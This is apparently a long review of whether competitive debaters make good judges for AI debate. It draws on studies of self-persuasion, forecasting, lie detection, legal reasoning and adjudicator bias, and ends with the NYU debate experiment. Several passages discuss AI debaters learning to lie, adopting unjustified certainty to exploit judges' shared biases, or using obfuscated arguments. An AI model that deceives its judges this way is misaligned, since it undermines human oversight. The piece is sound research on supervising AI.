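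Among debaters with more years of experience than the median, the factual gap was about 4 points, compared with 10 among the rest. The figures were almost the same when debaters were compared by how often they had got past the preliminary rounds of big tournaments. The gap in confidence was around 6 points whatever their experience. Experience was not randomly assigned, however, so the factual gap may be smaller among experienced debaters because people who are easily carried away by their own arguments tend to give up debating. Raising the prize for accuracy from 5 to 50 euros had no clear effect on either gap.

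Part of the explanation is that debaters came up with nearly one more argument for their own side than for the other, and seem not to have allowed for this when they judged how strong their side was. Schwardmann and colleagues estimated that this imbalance accounted for 44% of the shift in confidence but only 14% of the shift in factual beliefs. Those estimates depend on the hard-to-test assumption that nothing else influenced both the arguments debaters found and what they believed.

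In *Polarized Speech*, Kish (2022) quotes Schwardmann as suggesting that a more collaborative approach might be needed to avoid self-persuasion. MacAskill wanted something similar, but the experiments did not include a collaborative debate for comparison.

Research on lawyers suggests that knowing advocacy can bias judgement does little to prevent it. In ten experiments with 3,104 people, *The automatic influence of advocacy on lawyers and novices* (Melnikoff and Strohminger, 2020) found that an incentive to advocate was enough to change people's beliefs about character, guilt and punishment. The effect also appeared in professional lawyers, who are trained to keep advocacy and judgement apart. Spamann (2020), in *Extension*, assigned law students to opposite sides of a classroom argument and asked them to predict the outcome. Within 40 minutes their predictions favoured their own side, and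 reminding them that prediction requires neutrality did not help. Debaters may likewise come to believe some of what they argue, even if they regard debate as only a game.

### From advocates to judges

These experiments are good evidence that debaters cannot fully control how arguing a side affects their beliefs. But in every experiment, the people who showed this bias had a side to argue, which a judge in an AI debate does not, so the results do not show that debaters are worse judges of other people's arguments.

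They also don't show that debaters are more prone to self-persuasion than other people, because no group of non-debaters argued the same motions. The limited indirect evidence suggests debaters are less prone to it. The average effect at the tournaments was only about a fifth of the average in earlier laboratory studies, which mostly used people with no special training. That comparison is loose, since laboratory researchers may have picked topics on which people were easy to sway, and journals may have been more likely to publish studies that found larger effects.

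The tournament adjudicators are a closer match for AI debate judges than the debaters are. At the online tournaments, they answered the same factual questions as the debaters before the round began, but had no side to defend. Their average belief fell between those of the two sides, and their answers gave them a 69.3% chance of winning the prize, compared with about 65.5% for debaters. This is consistent with having a side making people less accurate, but adjudicators may also have known more to begin with, because they weren't randomly assigned to the role.

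Under the prize formula, anyone who answered 50% to every question would have had a 75% chance of winning (1 − 0.5² = 0.75). Adjudicators and debaters both did worse than this because their answers strayed further from 50% than their knowledge justified. That is poor calibration, which is a flaw in a judge whose stated confidence matters. The result is limited evidence, though, because there were only 30 factual questions, many of them about obscure statistics, and the adjudicators had not yet heard any arguments. People with no debating background might have done just as badly.

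Adjudicators anticipated the debaters' bias. When Schwardmann and colleagues asked them to predict both sides' answers, they expected a gap in factual beliefs of 10.5 points at the online tournaments, where the real gap was 7.8. Their predictions about confidence were even closer. This suggests they know how arguing a side affects other people, but not that they would notice their own bias.

Judges do have opinions, so the results on politics may be more relevant to them than the results on assigned sides. Before the debates, debaters whose politics matched a motion gave convenient facts a probability 4.6 points higher than other debaters, and afterwards the difference was 1.4 points. Many of them had just argued against their own politics, which a judge would not do, and the two estimates are imprecise enough that the fall could be due to chance. Still, it is a hint that hearing both sides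 can weaken a prior opinion when the listener doesn't have to defend it.

But a judge who decides early that the first AI debater is right, and then questions only the second, may collect arguments about as unevenly as a debater does during preparation. It is unknown whether this produces the same shift in belief, or whether tournament experience would make it better or worse.

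## The case for choosing judges by measured accuracy

Someone recruiting judges may not need to know whether debating improves judgement or distorts it. They could have every candidate judge a set of debates on questions with known answers, and keep the people who pick the true answer most often. On this view, a debating background is at best a rough stand-in for an ability that the recruiter can measure directly, so a candidate who scores well should be chosen over a champion debater who scores badly.

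Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell made the main case for this approach in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, though they were not writing about competitive debaters. They wanted researchers to find out by experiment who judges well, and they warned that knowing a subject may be quite different from being good at judging debates about it.

### The threshold model

Irving and Askell's intuition is that AI debate fails below some threshold of judging ability. They reason that a strong judge can follow arguments they could not have come up with, and can check whether those arguments are consistent with themselves and with facts the judge can verify. An honest debater can make up for some weaknesses in a judge by directing them to a fact they had not thought to check, or by pointing out a bias they are willing to correct. But if the judge enjoys having a bias confirmed, or will not accept evidence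 that a favoured source is wrong, a debater's best strategy may be to lie.

If there is a sharp threshold, a small difference in ability between two candidates could decide whether debate works at all. But Irving and Askell noted that debate might work only some of the time across a very wide middle range of ability, or that the threshold might vary so much between questions that even strong judges would fall short on many of them. If the threshold varies that much, no single score could show that a judge is good enough for every debate, since someone might be good enough to judge debates about the plot of a story but not nearly good enough to judge debates about a drug trial.

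### Superjudges

Irving and Askell hoped that researchers could find, train or assemble "superjudges" who judge well enough for honesty to be the winning strategy. They pointed out that AI developers can train their judges and drop anyone who remains unreliable. Most social scientists have less freedom to do this because they want to describe typical people.

Whether superjudges exist depends on several things that nobody knew in 2019, including how well people judge without selection or training. Irving and Askell's informal trials are weak evidence on this. In one, the lay judge sided with the liar, while in the next, about how fast quantum computers could solve a type of logic problem, every judge picked the honest debater. Irving and Askell warned readers not to treat the transcripts as data.

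Researchers would also need a way to tell good judges from bad ones. Irving and Askell suggested comparing a judge's verdicts with those of other judges, experts, or people who had more time to think. Ideally the method would work without the true answer, but researchers would still need questions with known answers to test it. The method could also introduce bias. For example, selecting judges who agree with experts might favor people who share the experts' blind spots.

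A judge's accuracy also needs to carry over from one subject to another. If a judge who does well on history questions does no better than average on biology, there is little reason to trust them on questions with no known answer. Irving and Askell thought skill in evaluating arguments might carry over even where knowledge does not. They also asked whether practice, peer review or formal training could improve judges, and whether teams would do better than individuals.

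### Evidence from forecasting

The idea of superjudges comes from research on "superforecasters", amateurs who predict world events unusually well. The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, recruited thousands of volunteers for a forecasting tournament that an American intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports results from the first two years. Volunteers gave probabilities for 199 questions, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012, and could update their answers until each question closed.

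The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score. For a yes-or-no question, the score is 2(*p* − *R*)², where *p* is the forecast probability and *R* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible scores 2. Someone who says 90% scores 0.02 if the event happens and 1.62 if it doesn't, while someone who says 50% scores 0.5 either way.

Mellers and colleagues randomly assigned volunteers to receive training or not, and to work alone or in a team. The training took about 45 minutes and taught people to start from how often similar events had happened, average several estimates, and watch for overconfidence. After the first year, the researchers put 60 of the best forecasters, roughly the top 2%, into five elite teams. The table gives average Brier scores (lower is better) for the second year, grouped by when people made their forecasts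 during the time a question was open.

| Group | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Team, no training | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Team, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

For people working alone, 45 minutes of training reduced the score (lower is better) by 8% or 9%, which is a good result for such short training. Untrained teams beat untrained individuals by a larger margin. The superforecasters did best by far, and in the middle weeks their score was about a third lower than that of ordinary trained teams.

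Selection does not explain all of that gap. The superforecasters also had each other's help, and they made an average of 7.8 predictions per question, compared with 1.6 in ordinary teams. The researchers didn't keep a randomly chosen half of the top forecasters in ordinary teams, so it is hard to separate the effect of talent from the effects of better teammates and more effort.

Still, the differences in accuracy between people were not just luck. *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019) reports that about 70% of superforecasters, the top 2%, kept their status from one year to the next, compared with the roughly 2% expected by chance. Across all forecasters, the correlation between one year's accuracy and the next year's was 0.65.

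The best evidence against relying on credentials comes from *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023), a review of what predicts forecasting skill. In one analysis of 515 forecasters, accuracy on a random half of their questions correlated at 0.75 with accuracy on the other half. Other comparisons of past and later accuracy gave lower correlations, between 0.18 and 0.54. Scores on reasoning and numeracy tests correlated with accuracy at 0.09 to 0.34. The correlations were only 0.03 to 0.13 for level of education and 0 to 0.15 for the h-index, a measure of how often other researchers cite someone's work.

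These figures probably understate how useful credentials are in a more varied group. Entrants to the tournament needed at least a bachelor's degree, and *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) describes its 743 participants as above average in intelligence and political knowledge. Education doesn't distinguish people very well when nearly all of them are well educated. Similarly, a debating record might be more informative about a random member of the public than about one of a hundred capable graduates applying to be judges.

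Some evidence also suggests that forecasting skill is fairly general. In Tetlock's earlier research on political experts, calibration within an expert's specialty correlated at 0.39 with calibration outside it, according to Atanasov and Himmelstein. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports that superforecasters stayed accurate across a wide range of topics for two years running. Both findings are about forecasting, so they don't show whether the skill transfers to other tasks.

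Forecasting researchers have had some success finding good forecasters without knowing the outcomes. In a study of 175 people that Atanasov and Himmelstein describe, those whose forecasts were closer to the group's consensus on some questions tended to be more accurate on others, with a correlation of 0.44. The method was slightly better at picking out poor forecasters than strong ones. Using it would be riskier in AI debate, where the debaters train on the judges' verdicts. If the debaters found an error that most judges make, the few judges who resisted it would disagree with the consensus and be mistaken for poor judges.

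### Why forecasting may be an easier case

Forecasters eventually find out what happened. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues noted that earlier studies had found good calibration among meteorologists predicting rain, expert bridge players and racetrack bettors, who all get clear, repeated feedback. Their own forecasters also got feedback, as Brier scores, but when volunteers forecast 100% early in the period a question was open, they were right only about 70% of the time. Judges in a working AI debate system would usually get no feedback, because nobody would know the true answer. They could get it only in training, on questions with known answers.

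Questions also stayed open for 102 days on average, so forecasters could read the news and change their minds, while a judge may have to decide after a single exchange.

Probably the most important difference is that nobody was trying to fool the forecasters, whereas AI debaters in training would do something very similar to studying their judges' habits and adapting to them. Irving and Askell therefore wanted experimenters to train the debaters first and test the judges afterwards. If the debaters were chosen at random, honesty might win only because the liars had not had enough practice. Similarly, a judge who scores 90% against clumsy liars might score much lower against good ones, and the ranking of candidate judges might change as well.

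### Lie detection

Lie detection resembles AI debate more closely in this respect, because the liar wants the judge to be wrong. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined research on 24,483 people who tried to tell lies from truths in real time, without training or special aids. They were right 54% of the time, barely better than guessing. They recognised 61% of truths but only 47% of lies, so they tended to believe people. This tendency should matter less in AI debate than in consultancy, because a judge can't believe two debaters who contradict each other.

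Professional experience did not help. In 20 comparisons, the gap between laypeople and professionals such as police investigators, psychologists and court judges was effectively zero (0.03 standard deviations). Professionals may spend decades deciding whom to believe without improving, because they get little feedback. A detective who believes a suspect's story, for example, may never learn whether it was true.

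The same research is a problem for selecting judges by accuracy. *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011), a set of four meta-analyses, cites later work by Bond and DePaulo that found hardly any difference between individuals in the ability to detect lies. If people are all about equally bad, measuring their accuracy is of little use and can even mislead. If every candidate had a true accuracy of 54%, about one in nine would still get at least 14 out of 20 questions right by luck, and a recruiter might take them for unusually good judges. A second test on new questions would expose the mistake.

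Whether AI debate would have the same problem depends on why people are so bad at detecting lies. They may rely on the wrong signs. For instance, people strongly associate lying with seeming incompetent (a correlation of 0.59 across the studies in *Why do lie-catchers fail?*). Or liars may give few reliable signs, in which case nobody could do well, however talented or experienced.

AI debate is meant to give judges more signs of whether an argument is sound by adding an opponent who knows the material and can point out any flaw. Judges then have something to reason about, so differences in their ability are more likely to show. If the honest debater can't explain the flaw, as happens with obfuscated arguments, the judge may have to decide which side seems more trustworthy, which people do badly.

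### Legal training

Professional experience looks much more useful in a study of legal decisions. Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016), in *“Ideology” or “Situation Sense”?*, gave two legal problems to 253 American court judges, 217 lawyers, 284 law students and 800 members of the public. In one, participants had to decide whether leaving reusable water containers in a desert wildlife preserve broke a law against leaving debris there. Some read that the containers belonged to a group helping immigrants, and others that they belonged to construction workers. In the other, a police officer had leaked confidential information to a family-planning centre, which was either for or against abortion. The owner of the containers and the centre's position on abortion made no difference to the legal questions.

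The public's judgments depended heavily on who owned the containers. Among people with a hierarchical and individualist outlook, 77% found a violation when the containers belonged to the immigrant aid group, but only 41% did when they belonged to construction workers. People with an egalitarian and communitarian outlook leaned the other way, with 52% finding a violation for the aid group and 74% for the construction workers.

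Across both problems, members of the public were 22 percentage points (±6) more likely to find a violation when that finding suited their outlook. The figure was 12 points (±14) for law students and 2 points (±14) for lawyers. Court judges were 5 points (±12) less likely, which is indistinguishable from no effect. Lawyers and court judges did not differ reliably, so Kahan and colleagues credited legal training and practice in general rather than experience presiding over cases.

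The neutrality of the lawyers and court judges seems to have been specific to legal reasoning. When Kahan and colleagues asked them about the risks of climate change, legalising marijuana and other disputed issues, they split along cultural lines much as the public did. Their neutrality may also depend on having no side to argue, given Melnikoff and Strohminger's results with professional lawyers.

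Tournament adjudicators may have a similar kind of neutrality. Fairly awarding a round to a team whose politics they dislike is a valuable skill, but it might not help them decide whether a claim about climate change is true. Kahan and colleagues also measured bias rather than accuracy. They chose laws with ambiguous wording, so there was no known right answer. Lawyers and court judges largely agreed, which suggests that they share a standard, but adjudicators could share one too without being any better at finding the truth.

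### Feedback on winning and feedback on truth

Experience seems to help when people find out fairly soon whether they did the task correctly. Forecasters see whether their predictions came true. Lawyers learn from courts and colleagues which readings of a law the profession accepts, and Kahan's problems required that kind of reading. Detectives often don't find out whether they were right. These fields differ in many other ways, so the pattern suggests that feedback matters but doesn't test the idea.

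Debaters get feedback on who won. If the pattern holds, years of debating should make them good at predicting what adjudicators will reward, and any improvement in finding the truth would be a by-product.

Measuring accuracy directly would avoid having to infer it from a debating record, but it is expensive. Irving and Askell could not rule out needing thousands or tens of thousands of people to judge debates and answer questions. To find 5,000 judges in the top 2%, a developer would have to test 250,000 candidates, each on enough questions to separate skill from luck. A debating record might still be a cheap way to decide whom to test first, if debaters pass more often than other applicants.

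## How consistent and how biased tournament adjudicators are

Debating tournaments keep good records of who judged each round and who won it. These records can show how often adjudicators agree, and whether their decisions depend on things that shouldn't matter, such as where a team comes from. They can't show how often adjudicators were right, because the official result is whatever the adjudicators decided, and there is no independent way to know which team deserved to win.

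Measuring adjudicators' consistency and bias is not a substitute for measuring their accuracy on questions with known answers. A consistent and unbiased adjudicator would still have voted for the false half-life in the tritium round.

### Working out accuracy from agreement

Suppose two equally able adjudicators watch the same two-team round and decide without conferring. Each has a probability *p* of picking the team that debated better, and their errors are independent. They agree if both are right, which has a probability of *p*², or if both are wrong, which has a probability of (1 − *p*)². If they agree on 75% of rounds, then

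*p*² + (1 − *p*)² = 0.75

and *p* is about 0.85, so each adjudicator picks the better team about 85% of the time. The equation has a second solution, 0.15, which would describe adjudicators who nearly always pick the worse team. Agreement alone cannot rule that out.

This estimate depends heavily on the assumption that the adjudicators' errors are independent. If they share a bias, such as always voting for the louder team, they can agree in every round without judging accurately. Suppose that in 20% of rounds, both adjudicators vote for the worse team because they like its speaking style. To reach 75% agreement overall, they need to agree on about 69% of the remaining rounds, and the same equation then makes each of them right in about 81% of those. Each would therefore pick the better team in only about 64% of all rounds, with the same overall agreement as before.

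Adjudicators' errors can also coincide without any bias. If half of all rounds are so one-sided that every adjudicator gets them right, and the rest are so close that they guess, two adjudicators will again agree 75% of the time, but each will be right only 75% of the time. The 85% figure is therefore optimistic for real tournaments, where some rounds are much closer than others and adjudicators learn their standards from one another.

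### Experienced adjudicators and newcomers

There are few published figures on agreement between judges. *Inter-Judge Agreement*, an analysis of two American speech tournaments held in 1990, reports a "paucity of literature" on the subject. The most useful data for debating come from the 2014 HWS Round Robin, an elite British Parliamentary tournament with 16 teams, where the organisers put a second panel of judges in the room.

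Thirteen of the 16 regular adjudicators had judged elimination rounds at the world championship. For the extra panels, the organisers recruited 40 university staff, academics and strong students who had no previous contact with competitive debating, and gave them about 30 minutes of instructions. Everyone judged in panels of three and wrote down their own ranking of the four teams before discussing it.

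Each panel of three judges compared four teams. That makes three pairs of judges and six pairs of teams, so there were 18 comparisons on which two judges could disagree about which team was better. The table gives the average number of disagreements and the accuracy this would imply if the equation above applied to each pair of teams.

| | Experienced adjudicators | Lay judges | Random rankings |
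|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreements per panel | 5.9 | 6.5 | 8.9 |
| Agreement on a pair of teams | 67% | 64% | about 50% |
| Implied accuracy, if errors are independent | 79% | 76% | about 50% |

The difference between the experienced and lay judges was not statistically significant and was smaller than the organisers had expected. The three experienced adjudicators did not all start with the same ranking in any of the 20 preliminary debates. In about 30% of the debates, the panel's initial rankings were far apart.

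After discussion, the lay panel's ranking differed from the experienced panel's on at most one pair of teams in 44% of cases, and on two pairs in another 28%. It never differed on more than four of the six pairs. But the differences added up over five rounds, and if the lay panels had decided the results, only two of the four finalists would have reached the final.

The lay panels differed from the experienced panels slightly less than individual experienced adjudicators differed from each other. This comparison doesn't show that experience makes no difference, because a panel's decision averages out some of its members' errors. Five rooms had enough volunteers for two lay panels, which differed from each other on an average of 0.8 pairs of teams and from the experienced panel on an average of 1.4. The lay panelists may have shared a slightly different standard from the experienced adjudicators,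 but five rooms are too few to tell.

The debaters' reputations could also have made the experienced adjudicators look more consistent than they were. The organisers hid the names of the teams' universities, but most of the adjudicators probably recognised the debaters, while the newcomers had never heard of them.

*Not a Judgement Call*, an article opposing lay adjudicators, argues that judging who would persuade an ordinary voter is a different task from being that voter. An adjudicator has to follow fast speeches, remember which team introduced each argument and keep a good enough record to discuss the debate in detail. The newcomers at HWS reached fairly similar results without years of practice at these skills, though they may have been worse at explaining their results. In a written AI debate, a judge can scroll up to see who said what, so this advantage of experience would probably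 be smaller.

HWS comes closest to directly comparing debaters and capable non-debaters as judges, and it found little difference in consistency. But both groups judged persuasiveness in human speeches, so the comparison can't show which group would be better at picking true answers.

### Consistency over a whole tournament

Adjudicators in British Parliamentary debate score each speaker as well as ranking the teams. *Summary for Debaters*, an analysis of 337 tournaments between 2020 and 2024, found that a team's total speaker score in the preliminary rounds predicted whether it would survive the elimination rounds better than the points it had earned from its rankings. Because adjudicators' scores predict later results, they must contain some stable information about the teams.

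The stable information might be about debating ability or about how well a team suits adjudicators' tastes. A team with a fashionable style would do well in both stages of a tournament if the adjudicators in both liked it.

Some of the inconsistency comes from how adjudicators use the scale. *Absolute Metrics and Ranking at Swiss Tournaments*, a companion paper, found that scores became more accurate when they were corrected for how generous each adjudicator was and how widely they spread their marks. Judges in AI debate may differ just as much in how they use confidence ratings. One judge's 70% might mean much the same as another's 90%.

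Another sign of inconsistency is circular results, in which team A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. Henson and Dorasil (2014), in *Judging Bias in Competitive Academic Debate*, found a significant number of these at the Tournament of Champions, a leading American high-school competition, between 2004 and 2009. Biased judging might explain some of them, but teams also have good and bad rounds, and C may have a style that A finds hard to answer.

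### Gender

Most research on bias concerns gender, and debaters did much of it. The 2013 volume of the Monash Debating Review, an annual journal published by an Australian debating society, included statistical studies of gender and home region and a survey about language.

In *Men Outspeak Women*, Pierson analysed 35,062 speaker scores from the European championships of 2001 to 2013 and one world championship. Men scored an average of 1.2 points per round more than women, about two-thirds of the 1.8 points a speaker typically gains from an extra year of experience. Men had also attended more championships, which explained part of the gap, but much of it remained. Pierson could count only previous European championships, so unrecorded experience may explain some of the rest.

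Women's lower scores could reflect weaker speeches rather than biased adjudicators, so Pierson compared the score each adjudicator gave a speaker with the scores other adjudicators gave the same person. No individual adjudicator showed clear bias after a correction for the number tested. Without that correction, 17 to 20% crossed the usual threshold for statistical significance, compared with about 5% expected by chance. Among the seventeen adjudicators who judged at both the European and world championships in 2013, those who favoured one gender at the first event tended to favour it at the second.

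These results suggest that some adjudicators consistently prefer men and others prefer women, but they don't show an overall bias against women. The preferences may really be for a style of speaking that is more common in one gender. Pierson also found no relationship between an adjudicator's gender bias and the skill rating that tournament organisers had given them. There was little data on each adjudicator, so Pierson could have missed a weak relationship.

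Lincoln-Douglas debate, a one-on-one American high-school format, has a similar gender gap in wins. Victory Briefs' *New Evidence on Gender Disparities in Competitive High School Lincoln-Douglas Debate* covers 89 tournaments between 2011 and 2016, using records from the website Tabroom. Young women were about 4 percentage points less likely than young men to win a preliminary round. With controls for individual and tournament characteristics, the gap was 2.5 to 3 points.

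Attrition may contribute to this gap. Among students due to graduate in 2016, young women who debated in their second year of high school were about 2.5 points less likely than young men to debate in their third, so the more experienced competitors were more often male. But adjusting for graduation year reduced the gap only from 3.8 to 3.5 points.

The gap was also twice as large in the first two rounds, at 5.7 points, as in later rounds. Tournaments pair opponents at random in the first two rounds and then match debaters with similar records. A debater who loses early because of a biased adjudicator will then face weaker opponents and find it easier to win, which partly hides the bias. But the gap would shrink in the same way if she lost early because she was less experienced, so the analysis can't distinguish bias from inexperience. Having a female judge made no detectable difference to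 young women's chances of winning.

Other studies disagree on whether there is a gap between men and women. Trice (2001), in *Differences in Success and Participation Rates Based on Sex in Academic Debate*, examined three national college policy debate tournaments a year for four years and found that men were 7% more likely than women to win an extra debate. Trice attributed at least part of this to sex rather than talent. That is difficult to establish from tournament results, because debaters' talent is usually measured by what adjudicators thought of them. Henson and Dorasil used the results of other rounds to predict who should win, and found no sex bias at the Tournament of Champions.

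In the first round of a Connecticut high-school tournament at Yale, where the organisers assigned 42 judges at random, male and female judges also each gave young men and young women almost identical average scores. In the second round, among teams that had lost the first, male judges gave young women higher scores than female judges did. This difference may well be due to chance, since it is one of many comparisons and comes from about 70 debaters.

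Experiments and transcripts are more informative about what adjudicators respond to. Matthews showed each college debate judge one of four videos in which an actor disagreed with the decision after a fictional round. The videos varied in the actor's sex and level of verbal aggression. Judges perceived the female debaters as significantly more verbally aggressive than the male ones. This is better evidence of a double standard than a gap in scores, because the experiment controlled what the judges saw. But the actors may have differed in more than their sex, and the judges were rating a debater's manner after a round, not deciding who won.

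Nguyen (2021), in *The (Great) Persuasion Divide*, analysed 1,517 speech transcripts from major university tournaments and instead found little evidence that adjudicators applied different standards to men and women, except perhaps for disfluencies (such as false starts). Women hedged more, had more disfluencies and gave longer, vaguer answers to opponents' questions. Nguyen concluded that women scored lower because their speeches had more of the features that lower scores and fewer of those that raise them.

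For AI debate, this explanation may be more worrying than discrimination would be. If hedging is one of the features that lower speakers' marks, adjudicators who are completely fair to both genders could still reward unjustified certainty in an AI debate. For example, an honest debater might write that a document "probably" supports its answer, while the liar writes that it proves the opposite.

### Home region and reputation

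In *Rooting for the Home Team*, Falkenstien studied the early elimination rounds of two world championships, in Manila and Berlin. Two of the four teams in these rounds normally advance, so a team's chance should average about 50%. Some panels included independent adjudicators, whom the organisers had chosen for their experience. In Berlin, only 21% of teams advanced when their panel had no independent adjudicator from their region, compared with 52% when it had one and 60% when it had two or more.

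The difference was larger when one team had at least two judges from its region and another had none. Across both championships, the first advanced 64% of the time and the second 20%. But in 26 match-ups in Berlin between teams with two independent adjudicators from their region and teams with one, each group advanced half the time. If adjudicators were simply voting for their own region, the teams with two should have advanced more often. Falkenstien suggested that a team mainly needs someone on the panel who understands its style and will argue for it.

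The main alternative explanation is that some regions had better teams and also supplied more judges. In the lopsided rooms, 55% of the teams without a regional judge were North American, while none of the overrepresented teams were. If North American teams were weaker in this format, they would have lost more often regardless of who judged them.

Falkenstien replied that regional judges also seemed to help underdogs. Teams not expected to advance did so 40% of the time with a regional judge on the panel and 25% without one. But a difference that size could easily be due to chance, so the reply is weak. The samples were also small, with 80 results for the comparison in Berlin and 50 for the lopsided rooms, and some teams appeared more than once.

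Henson and Dorasil also found regional bias, at a different kind of tournament and with a method that tried to account for each team's quality. This makes it less likely that Falkenstien's result was a fluke. They also found a bias towards one side of the motion.

Reputation might have a similar effect. At a McGill University tournament in 2006 with 188 usable rounds, teams from four well-known universities won more often than their speaker scores in other rounds would predict. A team from one of the four had about a 27-point advantage over a team from elsewhere in an otherwise even round. But a few speaker scores are a rough measure of ability. If the well-known universities had better debaters than those scores showed, their teams would have won more often even without favouritism.

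### Language and the scoring system

Adjudicators can easily worsen the disadvantage of debating in a second language. Buckley, in *Language, cultural and religious discrimination in debating*, recalled that several adjudicators claimed they could not understand a teammate from Indonesia, who was teaching undergraduates in English at the time. Buckley surveyed 1,022 debaters from 35 countries. A third said they had experienced discrimination because of their language, race, religion or nationality, as did 40% of those who spoke English as a second language. Half agreed that judges gave priority to Western examples.

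Many debaters in the survey felt unfairly treated, but the survey did not measure how many decisions were wrong. Buckley circulated it on Facebook under the title "Experiences of discrimination in debating", which probably attracted people who had experienced discrimination. The answers covered insults at social events as well as judging.

*Summary for Debaters* tested tournament results for language bias by comparing teams' speaker points with what their team points would predict. In recent years, teams who spoke English as a second or foreign language seldom lost more than one speaker point to unexplained bias over a whole tournament, which is close to zero. This estimate depends on a correction for a flaw in how tournaments rank teams.

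*Punished for Doing Well*, another companion paper, simulated tournaments with unbiased adjudicators and found that the rankings were still biased against strong teams. After each round, organisers match teams with similar records, so a strong team that wins early then has to earn its points against other strong teams, while a weaker team gets easier opponents. In a simulation of a tournament like the 2024 world championship, a strong team that deserved to reach the elimination rounds missed them more than 40% of the time.

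This can easily look like prejudice. If a group of teams is slightly weaker on average, they meet easier opponents and collect more team points than their ability deserves, so their speaker scores seem low for their team points. A researcher who didn't allow for the pairing system might conclude that adjudicators were marking the group's speakers down.

But the correction cannot completely rule out bias among adjudicators, because the same people decide the rankings and the speaker scores. If they undervalue second-language speakers equally in both, the two measures will match and the comparison will not reveal the bias. *Summary for Debaters* also found no bias when it compared speaker scores with elimination results, but adjudicators decide those results too.

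### Politics

In *The "dirty slate"*, a thesis on American parliamentary debate, Gantt (2005) analysed tournament results and surveyed people's perceptions, and concluded that both pointed to political bias.

Results of this kind are hard to interpret because the two sides of a motion are rarely equally easy to defend. If the left-leaning side wins 60% of rounds on a motion about prisons, adjudicators may favour the left, or that side may have better arguments. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would need adjudicators with different politics to judge the same speeches, so that the motion could not explain any difference in their decisions.

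Complaints about political judging have continued. In The Free Press, an American news outlet, former debate champion James Fishback accused high-school judges of deciding rounds on ideology. More than a hundred coaches, parents and debaters then wrote to him about their own experiences. The response shows the complaint is common, but people who thought their judge had been fair had little reason to write.

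Political bias may be no worse among adjudicators than among everyone else. Across psychology experiments on partisan bias, liberals and conservatives were about equally biased, with average correlations of 0.235 and 0.255. But if adjudicators are as biased as other people and mostly share the same politics, their errors will tend to go in the same direction. They will then agree more often, and estimates of their accuracy based on agreement will be too high.

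### What would carry over to AI debate

Some of these biases should have little effect in a written AI debate, because the text has no accent and the debaters have no gender, home region or famous university. Reputation could still bias judges who knew which company had built each system, but experimenters can hide that.

Judges would still have political views, which could easily affect their verdicts on questions such as the effects of immigration or gun laws. They would also still prefer some styles of arguing to others, and part of what looks like gender or regional bias at tournaments may be a preference for a familiar style.

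The order of speeches may matter too. At HWS, both kinds of panel gave the fewest points to the team that opened the debate and favoured the team that closed it. The world championship that year had a similar pattern. At HWS the pattern was stronger among the newcomers, so it is unlikely to come from a habit that people pick up from debating. AI debate researchers would therefore need to balance the order of speakers whoever the judges were.

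In *A Data Blueprint for Adjudicating AI Debate*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues propose studying other biases, including giving too much weight to whatever came first and letting a source's prestige make a weak argument seem credible. They have not yet measured these biases.

Preferences that judges share would do more harm in training than random inconsistency. Suppose judges pick the wrong answer in 15% of debates. If the errors are random, the honest side wins 85% of debates whatever the liar does, so training still rewards honesty. If most of the errors occur when the liar sounds certain and the honest debater hedges, training will teach the liar to sound certain, and the error rate will rise. A panel of adjudicators who often disagree for unrelated reasons might therefore be safer than one whose members agree because they share a preference.

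None of these studies shows that adjudicators are more biased than other people. Only HWS had a comparison group of non-debaters judging the same rounds, and the one bias it measured in both groups was stronger in the newcomers. Members of the public might well have given accents or home teams more weight than adjudicators did.

Researchers could learn more from tournament records if they knew what the speakers had said. Liu and colleagues point out that existing collections rarely include the speeches, the evidence and the adjudicators' reasons together. With all three, researchers could check the factual claims in each round and count how often adjudicators credited false ones. The rules would have required adjudicators to accept many of those false claims, so researchers would also have to ask the adjudicators which ones they had believed.

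## The New York University experiment with debaters as judges

The closest test of competitive debaters as judges is a 2023 experiment at New York University (NYU), which Julian Michael, Salsabila Mahdi, David Rein and colleagues reported in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. They wanted to know whether judges do better with debate than with consultancy. They hired debaters mainly to get strong arguments for both sides, but the debaters also took turns as judges. The results therefore show how well a group of mostly debaters judged, but not whether other people would have judged the same debates better or worse.

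The results from the sessions with AI debaters are outdated because the AI was GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, which later models have long since surpassed. The sessions with human debaters are less outdated, because the humans were standing in for AI systems that could argue well.

### Participants and task

Nineteen people took part, all as both debaters and judges. Fifteen had at least a year of competitive debating experience. Twelve of these were undergraduates on NYU's debate team, and three were members of the research team. The other four were three more members of the research team and a master's student who had studied Jewish legal reasoning and argumentation for six years.

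In a later talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael said that the group had hired "half of the NYU debate team". Slides from NYU (2023) describe the team as highly competitive. But a year of debating is a modest requirement, and the researchers didn't report how often each person had won at tournaments, so the experiment is better evidence about people with debating experience than about champions.

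Each debate was about a science-fiction short story of roughly 28,000 characters, which the debaters could read but the judge could not. The judge saw a question about the story and two possible answers. Michael and colleagues took hard questions from an existing reading test, leaving out any that a reader could answer from a sentence or two, because a single quotation might have settled the debate. Most people who had only 45 seconds with the story got the chosen questions wrong, while everyone who had unlimited time got them right.

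The judge first gave a probability for each answer. Both debaters then wrote opening statements at the same time, and afterwards they took turns. Each turn could be up to 750 characters, including up to 250 quoted from the story. The software highlighted real quotations in yellow, so a debater could choose a misleading passage but couldn't invent one. After each round, the judge could ask questions, gave new probabilities, and decided whether to continue. In consultancy, one expert could write as much as two debaters combined and argued for the wrong answer half the time.

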